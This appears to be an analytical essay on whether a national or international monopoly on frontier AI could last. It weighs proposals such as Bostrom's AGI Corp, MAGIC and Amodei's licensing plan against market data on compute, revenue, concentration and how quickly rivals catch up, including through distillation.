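# Whether a national or international monopoly on advanced AI would be stable

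## What a monopoly on advanced AI would be, and what would make it stable

A monopoly on advanced AI is an arrangement in which one organisation builds the most capable AI models, or one authority decides who may build or release them. No such monopoly exists, since several companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build these models, and no government or international body has the exclusive right to build them. In recent years, some researchers and the head of one leading AI company have proposed ways to create something like a monopoly, mostly because they think the technology is too dangerous to develop competitively.

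A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model's output comes close to what its developers want. The finished numbers, called the model weights, hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A thief who copies the weights therefore gets the whole product, and the owner may not notice the theft.

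Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that these open-weight models matter so much to the debate because other people can reuse, modify and adapt them. Most are not fully open source, because their developers keep the training data and training code private. A company can release the weights of a closed model whenever it likes, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

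Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, comes from specialised chips in data centres. Developers also need data and algorithms. But *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that software and data are easy to copy, share and steal, while advanced chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. Plans to keep competitors out therefore tend to start with the chips.

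"Frontier model" is the most loosely defined of the basic terms. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), some people define it by dangerous capabilities, some by the amount of training compute, and some dismiss the phrase as hype. The safety commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit use a relative definition, in which a frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones in existence. This definition suits the question of monopoly best, since a monopolist has to stay ahead of everyone else as models improve.

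### Four arrangements under one word

A single company might outcompete the rest. Better models would bring in more customers, the revenue would pay for larger training runs, and the leader's gains might compound once AI produces technical insights. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this outcome de facto hegemony, and it could happen without anyone planning it. The closest thing to a deliberate proposal is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do.) One version of Bostrom's model has a single American "AGI Corp" with shares on sale worldwide. The government could help it dominate the market by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waiving antitrust law so that it could buy them up. Bostrom does not choose between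 this version and one with many companies.

A government could instead gather its country's developers into one national project. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Bostrom credits Leopold Aschenbrenner with the idea of an American "Manhattan project for AI". Aschenbrenner envisions the American project racing a Chinese one, so its monopoly would be only domestic, and the world would have at best a duopoly.

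Several governments could also share a project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the purest case, a body that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. But a shared project is not necessarily a monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers", roughly the states with real AI capacity other than the United States and China, could build its own frontier models. Such a partnership would add a competitor. More generally, Bostrom points out that rival companies and national programmes would continue alongside a "CERN for AGI", named after the European physics laboratory, unless every capable country also agreed to ban them.

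In all these cases one organisation builds the AI, at least within some territory, which is called a production monopoly. Under a single licensing regime, by contrast, many organisations build frontier models, and one authority decides who may build or release them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, bases his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which makes no aircraft but sets rules for competing manufacturers. He would require every model above a compute threshold to pass outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) extend licensing to the global level, with an international body that certifies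 countries rather than individual companies.

The licensing authority has a monopoly on granting permission, but not on producing AI. Weights, chips and skilled staff remain spread across many companies, and customers can still change supplier. The authority's weak point is its limited reach, since a developer outside its jurisdiction can publish weights without its permission. Amodei's version applies at release, so a company could presumably train a model, fail the tests and still keep the model.

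The two kinds of monopoly sometimes overlap. Bostrom notes that the United States could make it illegal to run an AGI project without a licence and then grant only one, which would turn a monopoly on permission into a monopoly on production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines approval of models within each country, an international agency to monitor the national regimes, a ban on advanced chip imports for states without a certified regime, and a joint American and allied project for the largest training runs. A government can also exercise some of this power without a formal licence, as the United States did in June 2026 when it cut off two models worldwide.

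### Why some people want one and others fear it

The main attraction of a monopoly is that its developer would have time to stop and test a worrying model without risking its lead, which a developer with competitors close behind cannot do. Supporters also expect tighter security, because there would be fewer systems to guard, and a single safety standard in place of each company's own.

The main fear is concentrated power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with considerable stated uncertainty, that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good. Few outsiders could detect misconduct without a competitor of equal skill, and China would probably speed up and try harder to steal the weights. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) adds the older antitrust worry that monopolies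 discourage investment and hamper innovation. Critics of licensing also complain that established companies will write rules their smaller competitors cannot meet. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes one critic's summary of Amodei's position: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition." Amodei's proposal includes safeguards against political favouritism and would limit the blocking power to the four listed dangers, but these measures do not address the cost to smaller competitors.

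A later note from the same research group, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours a joint project, on the grounds that several governments would restrain one another. The two notes differ less than they seem to, because both treat concentrated power as a central danger. It is unclear whether checks in a charter would hold once the project had built AI worth seizing.

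Some people want to keep rivals out of advanced AI without creating a monopoly. Anthropic, for example, has argued that democracies should use their advantage in compute to stay ahead of China, and many companies would share that lead.

### Three tests of stability

Whether a monopoly would be good and whether it would last are separate questions. An arrangement counts as stable if it passes three tests:

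- **Entry:** no outsider can enter with a comparable model.
- **Defection:** no member gains by breaking the agreement or leaving it.
- **Support:** the arrangement keeps enough political and legal backing to survive a change of government.

A monopolist can keep outsiders out by law, by controlling something they need, or by being so far ahead that nobody tries to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the last option appealing. They suggest that if major actors such as the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, even other great powers might have no hope of catching up. Such a monopoly would need much less policing. The protection a lead gives depends on the capability lag, the time a follower needs to match what the leader could already do. In 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues put the usual time to replicate an AI achievement at months or less, and *Beyond the Binary* likewise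 describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones in a few months. The lag might grow if AI begins to generate compounding insights for whoever has the most advanced systems. With a lag of months, though, a lead alone is a poor barrier, and the monopolist would have to extend it by other means.

The word "comparable" raises another problem. A follower who takes two years to reach today's level will be behind the frontier by then, but its model will still be able to do whatever made today's models worrying. A monopoly could therefore pass the entry test without providing the safety people wanted from it. If even modest AI lets someone develop a powerful biological weapon, as Emery-Xu and colleagues think likely, then a monopoly at the frontier is not enough and some form of worldwide verification is necessary.

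Who might defect depends on the arrangement. In a joint project, a government might train models in secret or seize the data centres on its own soil. In a national project, a company or research team might leave. Under a licensing regime, a developer might release a model without approval, or a country might weaken the tests to attract business. A lone company has no fellow members, but its host government might expropriate it, and Bostrom discusses in an appendix how to prevent this.

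The temptation to cheat is largely a matter of timing. For inspection-based agreements, and by extension for an international monopoly, Emery-Xu and colleagues would have planners estimate how long the others need to discover a violation, how long the cheater needs to "break out" with a dangerous capability, and whether the others can stop the programme in between. Put as a rule of thumb:

time to discover + time to respond < time to break out

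If the inequality fails, the cheater succeeds before others can punish it. Many agreements survive slow responses to cheating because a state that cheats today has to deal with the same partners next year and can expect them to retaliate. With transformative AI, a single breach might give the cheater so much power that its partners could no longer retaliate, which would remove the usual reason to comply.

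Many of these plans are weakest on political support. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set feasibility aside. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the head of the American delegation spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A joint monopoly would require the US government to reverse that position and the next administration to maintain the reversal.

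A monopoly's stability depends partly on its legal form, because a statute or treaty is usually harder to undo than an understanding between officials and companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports on an understanding of this kind, a voluntary framework for frontier models that came out of an August 2026 White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Bostrom would rely on owners as well as laws, because influential people in many countries who held shares in AGI Corp would have a personal reason to defend it against whoever takes office next.

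The tests also depend on one another. Once an outsider catches up, members who closed their own programmes have less reason to stay in the monopoly, and politicians have less reason to keep funding it.

### How long it would have to last

Not every proposal needs a permanent monopoly. Forethought's 2026 plan aims for "at least a short-term monopoly" on developing AGI, and its author sees great value in a developer being free to stop work for even a few months. The plan's draft treaty is an interim one, which members would have to replace with a definitive treaty within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Bostrom also intends the AGI Corp model for an intermediate stage, before full superintelligence. By contrast, Hausenloy and colleagues want a long-term moratorium on development by everyone else, and an aviation-style licensing agency would have no natural end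 date.

The treaty's "short-term" period could be rather long, because the five years begin only when AGI arrives, and the members would have to stay together and keep outsiders out before then as well. If governments signed in 2027 and AGI came in 2030, the interim period could last eight years, until 2035. If AGI were slow to come, it could run until 2045, through five American presidential elections. Even then, the definitive arrangement might keep the exclusivity, since the draft sets only a deadline for the members' decision.

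The longer a monopoly has to last, the harder these tests are to pass. For a pause of a few months, a lead of a few months might be enough, and there may be no election in that time. Over a decade or more, an outsider would need fewer and fewer chips to reach any fixed level of capability, because the computing power needed for a given training run falls significantly every year, as Emery-Xu and colleagues observe. The balance of power on which members based their agreement may also shift.

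A temporary monopoly also has to end, and that may be harder than starting it. Forethought's 2024 note raises the problem of what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power. An expiry date is one of those checks, and the project would have to honour it while it had sole control of the most capable AI in the world.

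## How many companies can afford to build the most advanced models

If frontier models became so expensive that only one company could earn back the cost, a monopoly would form without any government keeping competitors out. In late 2026 the industry is some way from that point. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) puts three American developers clearly ahead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Behind them it lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, but no European company. SpaceX also belongs in this second group because it owns xAI, which makes the Grok models.

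### Revenue, spending and compute

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so their accounts show most clearly what AI models earn. This is hard to tell for Google, Meta and SpaceX, which have large businesses besides AI. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times its revenue a year earlier, according to the share prospectus that Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the same period, to $10 billion, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The gap between the two figures is approximate because the companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

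Anthropic and OpenAI both lost money in the third quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit the quarter before. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to a Russian news report, Statsenko (2026), *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд*. Much of their spending goes on compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

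The largest spenders are the technology companies that build the data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects their forecasts of capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Only part of this pays for frontier models. For example, much of Google's compute is unavailable to its AI lab because the company rents it to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the business.

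The research group Epoch AI estimates how much compute the developers themselves use. It converts each chip into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, based on how many operations each can perform per second. Companies rarely disclose which chips they have, so *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) relies on indirect evidence such as electricity capacity and spending, and its ranges are wide. The table gives the figures for December 2025 from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026). The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

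| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

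The squares add up to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the standard measure of concentration. A monopoly scores 10,000, five equal firms score 2,000, and these five score about 2,220. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table leaves out Chinese developers, and including them would lower the index, though probably not by much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts all Chinese companies together at just over 5% of the world's AI compute, a share that has fallen over time.

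An index like this depends heavily on how one defines the market. Counting only OpenAI and Anthropic, and using revenue instead of compute, would give a score of about 5,300. Even with a well-defined market, the index is weak evidence of market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers. The HHI is more useful here as a measure of how far the market is from monopoly. One company would have to absorb or outlast four others of broadly similar size before the index reached 10,000.

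### How often the lead has changed hands

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue at some point in the past year. OpenAI's reported growth implies that it had revenue of roughly $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic had $1.4 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion and OpenAI had somewhat under $7 billion.

The lead in model quality has changed hands much more often. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, OpenAI held first place until March 2024. Anthropic then took it, followed by Google in August 2024 and xAI in February 2025, and OpenAI returned to the top more than once in between. These votes are a crude test of quality, but the record is hard to reconcile with one company steadily extending its lead.

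The pattern continued in 2026. At the start of June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in the lead but said this "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI effort. By November, OpenAI had regained momentum with new models and aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower summer to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'.

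### Why one supplier would be cheaper

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market at a lower cost than two or more firms could. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, the condition for two firms is:

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

Suppose that training a model costs a fixed amount F and answering each request costs c. If two groups of customers make q₁ and q₂ requests, one company serving both groups pays F + c(q₁ + q₂). If a separate company serves each group, the two companies together pay 2F + c(q₁ + q₂), because each has to train its own model. The second company adds F to the total cost, however large the market is.

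In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded on grounds like these that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, while they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra put more weight on the fierce competition they saw among the leaders, but still thought that economies of scale and scope might concentrate the market later. They worried that the market could "tip" towards a company with only a small lead, and that companies could integrate vertically, controlling several stages of production, such as the data centres and the models that run in them.

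Fixed costs make up a smaller share of spending in AI than in software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, a cost that doesn't depend on sales, and about half went to serving users, a cost that grows with every request. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments and relatively little to final training runs.

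The cost per request can also rise as a company grows. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. A competitor with idle chips could have served some of Anthropic's customers for less, so the inequality above may not hold in that case. This exception is probably temporary. Anthropic expects to replace the expensive capacity with cheaper long-term capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

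### How many firms the market can support

A natural monopoly can still have several firms. Duplicate training runs waste money from society's point of view, but a second company will pay for its own if it expects to profit. The Cournot model, a simple model of competition, shows how the number of surviving firms depends on costs.

In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given, and the price falls as total sales rise. Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is total sales, and let each unit cost c to supply. With n identical firms, each one sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units and earns a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1) on each. Multiplying the two gives its yearly profit before fixed costs:

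A/(n + 1)², where A = (a − c)²/b

A stands for the size of the market. Firms keep entering as long as this profit covers the fixed cost F, so the number of firms is √(A/F) − 1, rounded down to a whole number. In the following table, A is $500 billion.

| Number of firms | Profit of each before fixed costs | Profit of all firms together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125.0 billion | $125 billion |
| 2 | $55.6 billion | $111 billion |
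| 3 | $31.3 billion | $94 billion |
| 4 | $20.0 billion | $80 billion |
| 5 | $13.9 billion | $69 billion |
| 6 | $10.2 billion | $61 billion |
| 7 | $7.8 billion | $55 billion |

If staying at the frontier costs $10 billion a year, six firms can cover the cost, but a seventh would lose money. At $100 billion a year, only one firm can cover it. An unprotected monopoly requires a fixed cost between $55.6 billion and $125 billion a year. Below that range, a second firm could enter at a profit, and above it, even a monopolist would lose money.

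OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of the real fixed cost, F. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and training, as in 2025, F is around $25 billion before salaries, and the model predicts three firms. The match with today's three leaders is weak evidence for the model, because the $500 billion is a round number chosen for the example, though it is the right order of magnitude. OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. If serving customers takes half of that, $54 billion is left, compared with the $69 billion that the table gives for five firms combined.

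Whether training costs outgrow the market matters more than the figures for any single year. The number of firms depends on the ratio of market size (A) to training cost (F), so it stays the same only if the two grow equally fast. Suppose F starts at $25 billion and triples every year while A doubles. The number of firms falls from three to two after one year and to one after two years. If instead A triples every year while F doubles, the number rises from three to four and then to five.

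Over the past year the market has probably grown faster than costs. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about triple that of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined quarterly revenue rose more than fivefold, from about $5 billion to $27 billion. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but even 47% a quarter is more than fourfold over a year. Neither costs nor the market can keep growing this fast for very long, and costs would overtake the market if customers lost interest before developers stopped building larger data centres. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of A, which depends on margins, and price cuts are reducing those. Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

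A Cournot model also assumes fairly mild competition, because firms in it limit their sales and so keep the price above cost. If companies with identical products competed on price, each would undercut the others until the price just covered the cost of serving customers. Nothing would be left to pay for training, so at most one company could survive even if F were small. Price competition between near-identical models therefore pushes the market towards monopoly more strongly than the table shows. The real market lies somewhere between these extremes because the products differ.

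The model also takes F as given, although companies choose it. The economist John Sutton showed in the 1990s that in industries where spending on research or advertising wins customers, a bigger market may not bring more firms, because the leaders respond by spending more. Similarly, a leading AI company could double its training budget to keep others from following. But a follower may be able to come close to the leader for much less than F by training on the leader's outputs or building on open weights, and a government may cover the cost for reasons other than profit.

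### What else pulls the industry together or apart

Large AI companies have advantages besides bigger training budgets. A developer can learn where its model fails from the data its customers generate, so in principle the company with the most users should improve fastest. But customers can object to a developer keeping their data. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems that held back Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

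Chips and experienced staff are scarce, so a company cannot immediately turn money into a better model. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), Anthropic had to tighten its limits on paying users at peak hours in March 2026 because it lacked capacity. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, but its models still fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to the same article. Meta's difficulty suggests that some rich companies could not build the most advanced models.

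Compute may be less of an obstacle to a newcomer than it looks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) finds that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A newcomer could in principle outbid some of the other users and rent the capacity, although the prices Anthropic paid for short-notice compute suggest this would be expensive.

Customers can leave easily, which helps smaller competitors. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts Anthropic's fixed bills for compute with its customers' freedom to go elsewhere at any time. So far most have stayed and spent more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its existing customers now spend roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But demand grew extraordinarily fast in that period, so the figure is weak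 evidence of what the same customers would do if a competitor offered a clearly better model.

The companies have also specialised to some extent. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to the investment firm InterCapital, while OpenAI depends more on consumers and has around a billion users. Companies that serve different customers can both do well for longer than the Cournot model implies, because neither has to beat the other in every market.

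In the model, a firm that cannot cover F leaves the market, but investors can keep an unprofitable firm going. OpenAI lost more than its revenue last quarter and stayed because its backers expect much larger profits later. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November and SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Even before its listing, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, enough to pay a fixed cost of $25 billion a year for almost six years. This support can end abruptly, and a collapse in share prices would probably reduce the number of firms faster than any change in training costs.

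Long contracts make it even harder for companies to leave the market. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported in September that Anthropic largely could not cancel $518 billion of compute commitments. A company in this position has a strong reason to cut its prices and keep its data centres busy, since it owes the money whether or not it has customers. This makes it harder for a would-be monopolist to wait for its competitors to give up.

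### Landlords, investors and competitors

The rivals are less independent than they appear in the table of compute shares. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

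Google is a shareholder in Anthropic, one of its main suppliers and a direct competitor. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, and InterCapital reports that in April 2026 Amazon promised to invest another $25 billion, $5 billion of it immediately. Microsoft, the best-known backer of OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

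Anthropic's deal with xAI is stranger, because xAI had built its Colossus data centres to train its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to rent capacity there. If the payments run from June 2026, they will total about $54 billion. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. A company that falls behind can evidently earn a lot by renting its compute to companies ahead of it, and this could make the industry more concentrated. xAI, for example, could stop competing at the frontier without being acquired, and a competitor would keep using its chips.

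A cloud company that rents computing power to an AI developer while also competing with it can raise its prices, give its own lab the best chips, or learn a great deal about the developer's plans. An investor with stakes in two competitors also has less to gain from a price war between them. But cloud companies depend on the developers too. Where's Your Ed At's *Am I meant to be impressed*, a newsletter article very critical of the industry, estimates that OpenAI accounts for at least 71% of Microsoft's AI revenue and Anthropic for 80% of Amazon's. If those estimates are even roughly right, Microsoft and Amazon would each lose most of their AI revenue by driving these customers out of business, and both would suffer if a competitor with its own data centres, such as Google, took the whole market.

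### What competition authorities have done

Authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain have examined these partnerships, and their inquiries into the main ones ended without undoing a deal. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information in January 2024 and published a staff report a year later. According to the report, the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, consultation rights and some exclusivity, and the developers had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' clouds. The staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the investors sensitive information about competitors, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

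The US Justice Department came closer to forcing a separation. After winning its case against Google's monopoly in internet search, it asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

In Europe the main question was whether the deals counted as mergers. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so it could not review the investment under EU merger rules. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not control. It had already decided in late 2024 that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell outside its powers because Anthropic's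 British business was too small. Anthropic now has $17 billion of revenue a quarter, so it would have trouble relying on that last argument.

The case for intervening early is that the first few competitors matter most. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which uses the same Cournot model to study how governments could distribute the profits of AI, notes that most of the change comes in going from one firm to a handful, and that going from ten to twenty-five makes little difference. By that reasoning, losing one of today's three leaders would harm competition more than losing several smaller developers.

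Competition authorities can do far more to stop competitors from merging into a monopoly than to stop one company from winning the whole market with better models. American law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means, but not by making a better product. EU and British law likewise punish the abuse of a dominant position but allow the position itself. Bostrom's AGI Corp would need an antitrust waiver because it would merge competitors.

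## How competitors catch up with the leader

A company that won the whole market with better models would keep it only until a competitor matched them, and followers have done that with relatively little money. The Beijing developer Z.ai had $105 million in revenue in 2025, less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Z.ai could also spend its investors' money, but the whole company was worth only $7 billion when it went public in January 2026. In June it released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

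### Ideas and people

Followers can learn a leader's methods, such as a better model design or a cheaper way to train a model, on the day the leader publishes them. Turning a paper into a working model still takes months, because the data, the code and many small engineering decisions stay inside the company. A leader can slow followers down by not publishing, and the top American developers now disclose little about how they train their best models. Followers can still learn from one another. For example, Moonshot AI released a technical report along with the weights of Kimi K3, its large 2026 model, as TechInformed reported.

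Secrecy also gives a leader only limited protection, because a company that sells a model shows everyone what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and kept most of the method secret. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. The blogger scaling01 (2026) suggests in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that catching up may be easier than leading, because followers can see from the frontier which way to go.

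Employees who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, and their new employer can start using it within weeks. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by March 2024 its model had replaced OpenAI's in first place on Chatbot Arena. Companies in California can do little to prevent such moves because state law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.

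Immigration rules can slow the movement of staff between countries, but they may also send people to competitors. The number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89% in recent years, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Many developers at American technology companies are foreigners, and the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) presents US restrictions on these workers as a hiring opportunity for European, Canadian and Asian labs. A government that excluded foreigners from a national project to protect its secrets would push out some people who already know them.

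### Falling costs

A follower can also wait until better algorithms make the leader's achievement affordable. If reaching some capability costs C at first and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, it costs C/fᵗ after t years. A rival with a budget of B can afford it when C/fᵗ = B, which gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

If C is $10 billion, B is $1 billion and f is 3, the rival arrives after about 2.1 years.

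*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known measurement of f. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. An eight-month halving time means f is 2.8. The table shows the waiting time in years for three budgets, with C still at $10 billion.

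| Halving time | f | Budget of $5 billion | Budget of $1 billion | Budget of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Real followers catch up much sooner than algorithmic progress alone would predict. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The two models have nearly the same score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, 150 and 148. If algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given capability every eight months, an elevenfold reduction should take more than two years, but Moonshot needed less than six months. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but it would have to be about seven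 times too high for algorithmic progress at that rate to explain the result.

This is probably partly because C includes the cost of finding out what works. Most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments, and a follower who knows how they turned out can skip many of them. Suppose $8 billion of the leader's $10 billion went to experiments that the rival doesn't need to repeat. The rival then has to cover only $2 billion, and with f at 3 it arrives after 0.63 years, or less than eight months. Cheaper chips and distillation shorten the wait further.

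### Distillation

To distil a model, a follower sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This copies the stronger model's behaviour on those questions, often including its reasoning, but not its weights. Distillation can take weeks, and it saves the follower much of the cost of producing good training examples.

The US government began to respond to this practice in April 2026, when a White House memo promised to help American developers share information and detect unauthorised extraction, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). In September, a public advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions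 of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said this breached the owners' terms of use and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

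China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September, Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly over computing power and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

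Some details of the American advisory are doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development also looks too strong. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens copied from another model could not replace ordinary training. They could still help a lot in the last stages, when a model learns to reason, write code or carry out long tasks from a much smaller set of good examples.

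If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, distillation is also fast. They report that Moonshot trained K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Fable 5 was offline for about half of that time because of the June cut-off. Data collected so late could presumably have shaped only the final stages of K3's training.

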